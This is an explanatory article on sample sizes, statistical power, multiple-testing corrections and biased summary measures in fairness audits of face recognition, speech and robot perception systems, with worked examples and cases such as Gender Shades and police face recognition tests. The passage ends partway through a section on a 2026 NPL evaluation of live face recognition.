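# Small samples and flawed study designs in robotics and AI fairness research

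## What does a fairness study measure?

A fairness study in AI or robotics compares how well a system works for different groups of people, such as women and men, children and adults, or people with darker and lighter skin. The system may be a program that recognises faces or transcribes speech, or a robot that depends on such programs. Audits of the person detectors in social robots found that they were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people, according to *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that humanoid robots may respond less accurately to some people because their face detection or voice recognition is less accurate for those people. When a machine moves, its mistakes can also cause physical harm. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) tested the software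 that self-driving cars use to find pedestrians because of the risk of unequal crash outcomes.

A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show why the average is not enough. If a test set has 90 cases from one group and 10 from another, a system that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong still has an accuracy of 90%.

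### One robot, two groups

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has to stop for anyone in its path. Its camera software scores how much whatever is ahead looks like a person, and the robot stops when the score is above a set value, called the threshold. Testers send 200 adults and 200 children across its path, and on 400 other runs they put an object there, such as a bin or a trolley. The robot stops for 190 of the adults, 170 of the children and 20 of the objects.

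The true positive rate is the share of cases the system should detect that it does detect, here 95% for adults and 85% for children. The false positive rate is the share of cases it should ignore that it wrongly flags, here 20 objects in 400, or 5%. A group gap is the difference between two groups in a performance measure, so the gap in true positive rate is 10 percentage points. Equivalently, the robot misses 5% of adults and 15% of children, so a child is three times as likely to go undetected. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is harder to dismiss, and Barocas and colleagues cite a warning that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%.

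When a robot mistakes a bin for a person, researchers can't count the false positive as an error about adults or about children, because a bin has no age. They can compare false positives across groups in face recognition, because each one involves a real person. For example, when a police camera system wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on a watchlist, researchers can record which group the passer-by belongs to and see which groups trigger the most false alerts. A study that measures only false positives or only false negatives will miss any gap between groups in the other.

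If the hospital lowers the threshold, the robot might stop for 198 adults, 192 children and 60 objects. The gap between adults and children would shrink from 10 points to 3 and needless stops would triple, but the software would be no better at telling a child from a bin. A gap therefore describes a system at a particular threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition, deals with this by fixing one threshold for each algorithm. In the false positive tests in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, that threshold produces 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, and NIST then looks at how far each group's rate differs from that figure.

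Even a well-measured gap does not show whether a system is fair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the best possible predictor will usually score differently across groups if the groups differ in ways that matter to the task, and that equal scores are not a reliable sign of fairness either. For example, children may be harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. That explanation does not help the child, but it affects what an engineer should do about the gap.

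Groups can also overlap. An intersectional group combines two or more attributes, such as Black women over 60, and such groups shrink quickly with each added attribute. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) starts from 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic.

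### Four kinds of study

Researchers get their counts in four main ways, each with a different unit of analysis (what they count as one independent observation).

The easiest kind of fairness study is a benchmark test, in which researchers run the system on stored data. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images and found that the miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Each observation behind that figure is one pedestrian in one image. The paper also reports that children fared significantly worse in 30 of 32 scenarios, where each observation is one detector paired with one dataset. Stored data often don't record which group each person belongs to, so someone has to guess from the picture.

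In a controlled test, researchers recruit people and have them walk past the camera or speak to the device under set conditions. They can ask participants about their age or ethnicity, and they can vary the lighting. Barocas and colleagues consider these data the best basis for firm conclusions, but also by far the most expensive to collect. Each observation is usually one trial, such as a single walk past the camera. If twenty people each walk past ten times, the study has two hundred trials but only twenty participants.

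User studies tend to measure how people behave around a robot and how they rate it, and each participant is normally one observation. Such work is worthwhile because robots share space with people. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) lists comfort, personal boundaries and social acceptability among the concerns that robots add to those about other AI. One typical finding, from a review of 46 social robotics studies cited in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, is that men tend to engage with robots more than women do. This difference in how people respond is not evidence that the robots' sensors fail more often for women.

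Finally, some studies use records from deployment, such as logs, alerts and complaints. Only these records capture the whole system in use, including the guard or police officer who decides how to respond to an alert, and NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real settings. However, the data include only what was recorded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition against shoplifters. Regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. This compares neighbourhoods, so any conclusion about the people in them has to be inferred. The same article counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, as of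 March 2026. This count proves that the harm occurs, but without a denominator it gives no rate for any group. Missed detections are even harder to find in such records, because a robot doesn't log a person it fails to detect.

### Chance error and systematic error

The hospital wants to know how the robot will perform with all the children who will ever cross its path. Those children are the population, and the 200 are a sample from it. Another 200 would have given a slightly different result, perhaps 166 detections or 175. Sampling error is the difference between the sample's result and the population's that arises by chance from who was in the sample. Nobody can know its size in a given study, but statisticians can work out its typical size, called the standard error, which is about 3 points for the robot's 10-point gap.

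Benchmarks raise the same issue less obviously. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistics for AI testing, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the larger set have a wider margin of uncertainty.

A confidence interval expresses that margin as a range. The 95% interval for the robot's gap runs from about 4 to about 16 points. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true gap. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular interval contains it.

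The p-value is the probability that a study would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no gap in the population and every other assumption behind the calculation held. For the robot it is about 0.001. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the other assumptions, because a small p-value can also mean that the testers broke their own protocol or picked the one comparison that looked striking. They also warn against reading the p-value as the probability that there is no gap, a very common mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians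 and statisticians read statistical results, and found misunderstandings in all of these groups.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists, where "detects" normally means finding a statistically significant result. The robot misses children three times as often as adults. With 200 people in each group, about nine in ten studies would detect a true gap like this. With 20 in each group, fewer than one in five would, and the rest would report no significant difference.

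These tools deal with random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but not with systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose the 200 children were all twelve-year-olds, but most children in the hospital's corridors are toddlers. Testing 2,000 more twelve-year-olds would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the people in the test differ systematically from those who will encounter the system. Equipment can also cause systematic error. NIST points out that a camera nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people photographs their faces at an angle, and that underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people raise the rate at which software fails to match them. More photographs from the same badly placed camera would repeat the fault.

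A large survey can be less accurate than a small one, as an example from public health shows. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, which typically had 25,000 respondents but no random sampling, was off by 37% on average. The smaller, a designed survey of about 2,700 respondents, was off by 14%.

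### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did more than any other study to make group-by-group reporting standard. Researchers had broken down face recognition results by group since the early 2000s, but few people outside the field noticed until Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

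Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one and 7.4% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. They ran the portraits through the products in April and May 2017. The group sizes below are calculated from their published percentages.

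| Error rate, spring 2017 | Everyone (1,270) | Darker women (about 271) | Darker men (about 318) | Lighter women (about 296) | Lighter men (about 385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Chance cannot explain the main result. IBM's error rate was 34.4 points higher for darker women than for lighter men, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 40 points. Chance could explain smaller differences in the same table. Face++ did best on darker men, with an error rate 0.1 points lower than for lighter men, but those rates represent about two and three mistakes respectively, so one more misclassified portrait of a darker man could have reversed the order.

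Buolamwini and Gebru also looked for systematic error. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have produced the gap. They repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and found the same pattern: Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. This is a good check, but it rests on small numbers. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and a product that misclassified 5% of such women would still make no mistakes on 27 of them about a quarter of the time. The two researchers allowed that skin colour might be a proxy for face shape or for styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports that skin type does not seem to be the deciding factor.

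These error rates are out of date. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. In a retest on the same portraits, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, showed disparities similar to the original ones. IBM has since given up face analysis and Microsoft has announced it was retiring its gender classifier, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini leads, no longer distributes the portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them.

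Later tests covered other tasks. In 2019 NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it examined, which match pictures of the same person rather than guess gender, performed differently across demographic groups. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that disparities were falling among the newest entries in NIST's tests of software that estimates age from a face.

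## How many people are needed to tell a real gap from chance?

Suppose testers ask 20 native speakers and 20 non-native speakers to each give a household robot one spoken command. The robot understands 18 of the native speakers and 15 of the non-native speakers. The success rates are 90% and 75%, and this gap of 15 percentage points comes from a difference of only three people.

The standard error of a gap between two separate groups of people is

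SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, not of trials. Each term is the variance of one group's rate, meaning the average squared distance between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population. The terms add up because each group brings its own sampling error to the gap. For the robot they come to 0.0045 and 0.0094, and the square root of their sum is 0.118, or 11.8 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, here from −8 to 38 points. The robot may serve both groups equally well, or it may fail non-native speakers far more often than this test suggests.

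The approximation becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the robot had understood all 40 speakers, both terms would be zero and the interval would run from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that a sample of 40 leaves no uncertainty. In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) recommend Robert Newcombe's method, which calculates a plausible range for each group's rate and then combines the two. It gives −9 to 38 points for the original result and −16 to 16 for the perfect one. Choi and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts which students will graduate. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men. The interval for that 6-point gap ran from −3 to 15.

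When the groups differ in size, most of the error comes from the smaller one. With 1,000 people in one group, 50 in the other, and a true rate of 90% in both, the large group contributes 0.00009 to the variance of the measured gap and the small group contributes 0.0018, twenty times as much. The standard error is 4.35 percentage points. Adding 1,000 people to the large group would reduce it only to 4.30, while adding 50 to the small group would reduce it to 3.15. A benchmark with a million images can therefore still give a very imprecise result for a group that appears in only 50 of them.

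For some measures, the n in the formula is also smaller than the number of people in the group. Only patients who have a disease count towards a program's true positive rate for it, so if one patient in ten has the disease, a group of 300 supplies about 30 observations.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, prefer a separate interval for each group to an interval or test for the gap, so that a domain expert can judge which differences matter. But readers tend to check whether the groups' intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. With 200 people per group and rates of 90% and 82%, the intervals run from 86% to 94% and from 77% to 87%. They overlap, yet the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02). An audit can avoid this problem by reporting an interval for the gap as well as one for each group.

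### From a gap to a sample size

Planning a study means running the same arithmetic backwards. Call the true gap d. The result will be significant at the 5% level if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around d in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the significance line:

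d − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so d = 2.8 SE

With n people in each group, the standard error is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]. Putting that into d = 2.8 SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. To tell 90% from 80%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and d² is 0.01, so each group needs 196 people, or about 200.

| True success rates | Gap | People per group | Expected failures in each group |
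|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | about 60 | 6 and 18 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | about 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 points | about 680 | 68 and 102 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 point | about 14,700 | 1,475 and 1,622 |

Because d is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. In two rows the error rate doubles, from 10% to 20% and from 1% to 2%. The second comparison needs more than ten times as many people, but the last column shows that the number of failures hardly changes, with a little over 20 in the better-served group and twice that in the other. When errors are rare, researchers should therefore work out how many errors they expect to see before deciding how many people to recruit. At NIST's threshold of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, telling that rate from double that rate would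 take about 785,000 independent comparisons per group, which would produce about 24 false matches in one group and 47 in the other.

The relation d = 2.8 SE also gives the smallest gap that a finished study could reliably have detected. For the household robot it is 33 points. This smallest detectable gap affects which gaps an audit finds. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited artificial data on 16 diseases, splitting the patients in 15 ways, for example by insurance or income, and ranked the splits by how many diseases showed a significant gap. That ranking correlated only moderately with the size of the gaps (0.56), and more closely with each gap's size relative to the smallest gap detectable in its groups (0.78). Splits with many sick patients in every group produced findings, while some splits with larger gaps did not.

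Where no formula fits, researchers can use simulation to estimate how many people a study needs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Researchers assume a true effect, generate thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A study of 25 people detects this preference about 30% of the time, and a study of 100 people detects it more than 80% of the time.

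Card and colleagues also estimated that only 46% of published comparisons between language models had adequate power. On one test set of 147 examples, a new model had to beat the old one by about 5 points for a study to have 80% power, but papers that claimed a new record on it reported improvements averaging under 2 points. Fairness researchers have a harder problem because the groups they compare contain different people, whereas two models can be tested on the same questions, so that question difficulty affects both alike.

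### Dividing a sample between unequal groups

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, work out how to split a fixed number of people between two groups. The best split is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, σ, which for a simple rate is √[p(1 − p)]:

share of group 1 = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

For true rates of 90% and 80%, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the most efficient split is three people from the first group for every four from the second. This requires 385 people in total, compared with 392 for an equal split. A much more uneven split requires far more people. If the second group makes up 7% of the population and the auditor takes a plain random sample, the study needs about 1,870 people, of whom about 131 would come from that group.

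Many audits cannot choose how many people to test from the small group, because the data include only so many of its members. To tell a rate of 90% from one of 80% at 80% power, the formula requires at least 126 people from the group with the lower rate. An audit with only 100 people from that group would fall short however many it tested from the other group.

For very small groups, no result can be significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes, for each group size, the lowest refusal rate that would count as evidence of disadvantage in automated decisions. For example, if a lending program refuses half of all applicants, the chance that it refuses all four members of a group by luck is one in sixteen, or about 6%, so no result for a group of four can reach the 5% level. A group of five can reach it, but only if the program refuses all five.

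The choice of measure matters as much as the split. Singh and colleagues trained a model on American census survey data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared white with Black or African American respondents, who made up about 7% of the data. These are the total numbers of people that an audit would need to detect the gaps they found, at the best split:

| Measure | Gap | People needed |
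|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
| True negative rate | 3 points | 6,540 |
| Share of "low income" predictions that are correct | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

The gap in true positive rate is larger than the gap in the first row, but detecting it takes 1.6 times as many people because only high earners count towards it. In the formula, the variance for a true positive rate is p(1 − p) divided by the share of true cases in the group. Singh and colleagues present the figures as illustrations. The figures are also slightly higher than necessary, because the tutorial uses the two-sided value of 1.96 for a one-sided question (does the gap exceed a set tolerance?). With the one-sided value of 1.64, each number would fall by about a fifth.

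All these formulas need a guess at the true gap, and the sample size they give depends heavily on that guess. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the groups' rates from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn against relying on preliminary results for the size of an effect, because they come from small samples and researchers tend to follow up the ones that look interesting, which are likely to be overestimates. A pilot that shows a 20-point gap would lead to a study of 60 people per group, which has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Starting from the smallest gap that would matter to the people affected is safer, although the study can still be too small if the true gap is smaller than that.

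### The best and worst of ten groups

The comparisons so far have been between two groups chosen in advance. Audits often cover many more groups and report the gap between the best-served and the worst-served.

If a system is right for exactly 90% of people in each of ten populations, the true accuracy gap between them is zero. But if an auditor tests 50 people from each, chance gives each group's observed accuracy a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The auditor then compares the highest and lowest accuracies. For ten draws from a bell curve, the expected distance between those extremes is 3.08 standard deviations, which here is about 13 points. With five groups it would be about 10 points, and with twenty about 16.

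A 13-point gap between two groups of 50 would be significant if the auditor had chosen those groups before seeing the results, because the threshold for such a pair is about 12 points. The threshold rises to about 19 points when the auditor picks the best and worst of ten such groups afterward. An auditor who tests that pair as if it had been chosen in advance will usually get a low p-value even when there is no real difference between the groups.

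The chance of at least one false finding grows with the number of separate tests. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one. With 20 tests, that chance rises to 64%.

Small groups also make measured gaps noisier. Choi and colleagues simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for everyone and, in a dataset of 1,000 people, compared a small group's false positive rate with everyone else's. When the small group had ten members, the middle 90% of the simulated gaps ran from 12 percentage points in its favour to 19 against it. Some audits in education research use ten as their minimum group size.

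Engineers may then try to repair gaps that do not exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains that when developers train a model to equalise results across ever finer groups, the uncertainty of each estimated gap eventually exceeds the gap itself. The training then fits the model to sampling noise. Choi and colleagues describe a worse possible outcome, in which a small minority group does well by luck, an auditor concludes that the system is biased against the majority, and the correction harms that group.

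### Why summary measures overstate the gap

An organisation that compares hundreds of candidate models across dozens of groups wants one number per model. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such summaries in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, including the best-to-worst difference, the best-to-worst ratio, the average distance from the mean, and the variance between groups. All six overstate the true disparity on average. This follows from how the measures work, so better data collection does not fix it. A distance cannot be negative, so when the groups are truly equal, any noise pushes it above zero.

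For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the excess:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

In the example of ten equal groups, the true variance is zero and each group's squared standard error is 0.0018. The observed variance therefore averages 0.0018, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 points due to chance alone.

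Lum and colleagues then divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups. With more groups, each contained fewer people, and every measure exaggerated the disparities more. This distorts comparisons between kinds of disparity. If an auditor sorts users into 15 age bands and 40 languages, the system will appear less fair by language than by age even when the true differences are the same size, and a company that acted on the figures would work on the wrong problem.

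Statisticians have used the correction implied by this formula since the 1950s. They estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it. The corrected variance is right on average, although analysts usually replace negative results with zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias. The corrected variance still needs a confidence interval, usually calculated with the bootstrap. A computer draws new samples at random from the data, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues found that this introduces a further bias, because the data already contain sampling noise and drawing from them adds more. They therefore subtract a second term to correct for the added noise.

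A test of this used 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each. When all groups were truly equal, the true variance of zero fell within none of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals, none of the singly corrected ones, and more than 99% of the doubly corrected ones. When the groups truly differed and varied in size, 10% of the ordinary intervals contained the true variance, compared with 60% of the singly corrected ones and 93% of the doubly corrected ones.

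The correction changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes, using a 1994 US census dataset that is common in fairness research. The test set was 86% white and 0.9% American Indian and Eskimo, and its oldest age band held about 15 people, or 0.1%. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero for both, so the disparities may exist, but these data are not enough to establish them.

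The method can mislead when groups are small, which is when it would be most useful. It estimates each group's standard error from the group's own results, so a group of one person or a group with a perfect score appears to have no sampling error. A variance is also an average over groups, so it can be close to zero even when a single small group fares very badly. Finding out whether any group suffers serious harm requires looking at each group separately.

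### Scores that depend on the size of the group

Even a single group's score can shift with the number of people in it. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) studied 21 common measures of classification performance and found two separate problems.

Small groups can only produce certain scores. Nine people cannot yield an accuracy of 90%, because eight correct answers make 89% and nine make 100%. If a system is truly right 90% of the time and an auditor sets a pass mark of 90%, a group of nine passes only when every answer is correct, which happens 39% of the time. With the same system, a group of ten is allowed one mistake and passes 74% of the time.

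The other problem is division by zero, which leaves the true positive rate undefined for a group with no true cases. Briscoe and colleagues counted how many of the possible results leave each measure undefined. There are 286 ways to divide ten people among correct detections, missed cases, false alarms and correct rejections. Accuracy is defined for all of them, but the true positive rate is undefined for 11, and the original form of the F1 score (a popular combination of precision and true positive rate) is undefined for 66. These counts understate the risk when true cases are rare. If one person in ten is a true case, a group of ten contains none 35% of the time.

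The way the software handles undefined rates affects the comparison. Suppose it records them as zero, and the true positive rate is really 90% for everyone. Groups of ten will then average 59%, while groups of 100 average 90%. An auditor would report a 31-point gap caused entirely by recording undefined rates as zero. Dropping undefined groups avoids the false gap but removes the smallest groups from the audit. The best course is to print "undefined" and the number of true cases.

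Small groups can distort other measures even without division by zero. Calibration error measures how far predicted risks are from observed frequencies. Petersen and colleagues point out that the standard versions come out higher in smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose a model gives everyone a 30% risk and is exactly right. The observed frequency will typically differ from 30% by about 1 percentage point in a group of 1,000 and by about 11 points in a group of ten. Calibration error ignores the direction of these differences, so they do not cancel out over many groups.

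Briscoe and colleagues took ten groups from a criminal justice dataset and an income dataset, drew a million random subsamples of every size from 5 to 150, and compared each subsample's score with that of the full group. The distortion was considerable below 50 people and negligible at around 100. These thresholds should not be treated as a general rule, because the comparison combined systematic shifts with random scatter, and some measures, such as plain accuracy, have no systematic shift at any size. A hundred people may still be far too few for a measure that depends on rare cases.

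Briscoe and colleagues also offer a test that accounts for group size. It compares a small group's score with the range of scores that groups of the same size would get if the system served them as well as it serves a reference group. For example, if the reference accuracy is 75%, an accuracy of 80% in a group of 100 is higher than about 90% of the scores that chance would produce. The test assumes the reference rate is known exactly, so it suits comparisons between a small group and a very large one.

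### Why significant results exaggerate

One might hope that a small study which reaches significance has at least proved its point. In fact it has probably overstated it.

If the true rates in two groups are 90% and 80%, a study with 50 people per group will estimate the 10-point gap with a standard error of 7 points. An observed gap normally has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so about 29% of such studies will reach significance. Nearly all of those will overestimate the gap, reporting about 18 points on average. If journals and newspapers report only the significant results, readers will believe the problem is almost twice as large as it is.

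When the true gap is smaller, a significant result can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose the true rates are 90% and 88%, and each study tests 100 people per group. Only about 7% of studies will find a significant gap. Among those, the average gap will be more than 10 points, five times the true gap, and about one in nine will show the wrong group as worse served.

Gelman and Carlin call these errors of magnitude and of sign. They calculate that at 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. A large sample doesn't prevent these errors if the effect is tiny. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value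 of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign about one time in five and would overstate the effect about eightfold.

Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these calculations help neither in designing a study nor in interpreting it. They attribute exaggeration to selective reporting of significant results. They prefer to state the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would have been significant, which is about 23 points for the household robot. They would also test whether the gap is larger than some minimum that matters, rather than whether it is exactly zero.

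The two sides disagree more about which calculation to use than about the danger of small samples. Gelman and Carlin's method needs an outside estimate of the true effect, which fairness researchers seldom have for a new system and a little-studied group. Researchers can calculate the critical effect size from the standard error alone, so any study can report it. But it does not show how misleading a particular finding may be, so when earlier studies suggest a likely size for the gap, it makes sense to use Gelman and Carlin's method too.

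### Should auditors correct for multiple tests?

The standard answer to the 40% problem is to use a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so ten tests must each reach 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends the correction for separate groups and advises more care when groups overlap, as women and Black women do. The 5% limit still holds when groups overlap, because the chance of at least one false finding is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, but the correction is then stricter than necessary.

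A less strict method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among the groups an audit flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it by sorting the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest and comparing the first with 1/m of the chosen level, the second with 2/m, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.041 and five larger than 0.1. An auditor would flag five groups without correction, four with Benjamini and Hochberg's method, and one with Bonferroni's. The paper's proof covers the case where the groups do not overlap and the reference rate is already known.

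The argument for correcting is that false findings do harm. Lum and colleagues note that retraining a model to remove a disparity tends to make it less accurate for everyone, so if there was no disparity, the model gets worse for no benefit. People who could fix real disparities will also stop listening to an auditor whose findings keep disappearing when rechecked.

The argument against correcting for multiple tests is that it hides real harm, especially in small groups, where power is already low. With 200 people per group, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 90% and 80%. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests cuts that chance to 51%, and getting back to 80% would take about 330 people per group. Corrections also create an odd incentive, because a company that examines fifty groups must meet a stricter standard of proof than one that examines two. This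 makes it harder for a more thorough audit to show that any particular group is worse off. Corrections reduce false alarms, which hurt developers, but they also lead to more missed gaps, which hurt the groups themselves.

Which side is right depends on numbers that researchers can at least estimate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) estimates them in simulations with 1,000 cases spread over 26 groups, measuring both the share of flags that are false and the share of real violations that the audit misses. The table below does the same for a simpler, hypothetical audit of 100 independent comparisons, with 200 people per group. In ten comparisons the true rates are 90% and 80%, and in the other ninety there is no gap.

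| Method | Real gaps found, of 10 | Real gaps missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini and Hochberg | about 4 | about 6 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| No correction, then a retest of flagged comparisons on new people | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The Bonferroni correction prevents about 4.5 false flags here but misses 5.5 more real gaps, so it is worth using only if a false flag does at least 1.2 times as much damage as a missed gap. That is hard to believe when the missed gap is a robot's failure to see children. If only two of the 100 comparisons contained a real gap, the correction would prevent nearly five false flags and miss about one more real gap. It would then be worth using if a false flag did at least a quarter as much damage as a miss. Auditors should therefore correct lightly or not at all when they have good reason to expect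 gaps, and firmly when searching through hundreds of arbitrary combinations.

Retesting works better than any of the corrections. The auditor takes each gap flagged in the first round and tests it again on new data at the ordinary 5% level. In the example, about 13 of the 100 comparisons need a second test, which makes the audit about an eighth larger. It finds more real gaps than Benjamini and Hochberg's method, with about as few false flags. But retesting requires more people to test. If a group has only 30 members in the whole dataset, there may be no one left, and the auditor will have to draw on data from other groups or publish a wide interval.

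## Does finding no significant difference show that a system is fair?

A test can fail to find a significant gap because no gap exists or because the test was too small to reveal one. Suppose a camera wrongly flags one person out of 50 in one group and none out of 50 in another. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 10 points higher in the first group to 5 points higher in the second. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this result that the camera treats both groups equally. The auditor can rule out a gap large enough to matter only if the interval is narrow enough to exclude gaps of that size.

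British police forces base decisions on results like this. Live face recognition compares every face that passes a camera, usually mounted on a van, with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers when the similarity score reaches a threshold. In a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Forces have since turned to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, for tests.

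### Five false alerts from one woman

In the summer of 2022, 401 people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each, mixed in with the ordinary crowd. They were extras from acting agencies and teenage police cadets. NPL first used the video to test NEC's NeoFace software. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video to test the Corsight software that Essex Police uses. To count false alerts, it compared the participants with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert was a mistake. The photographs were divided evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women.

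Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. At that setting, the software recognised participants on 89% of their walks when their photographs were on the watchlist. It produced seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, a rate of 0.17%. NPL found no significant difference between demographic groups in either measure and judged the software equitable at this threshold.

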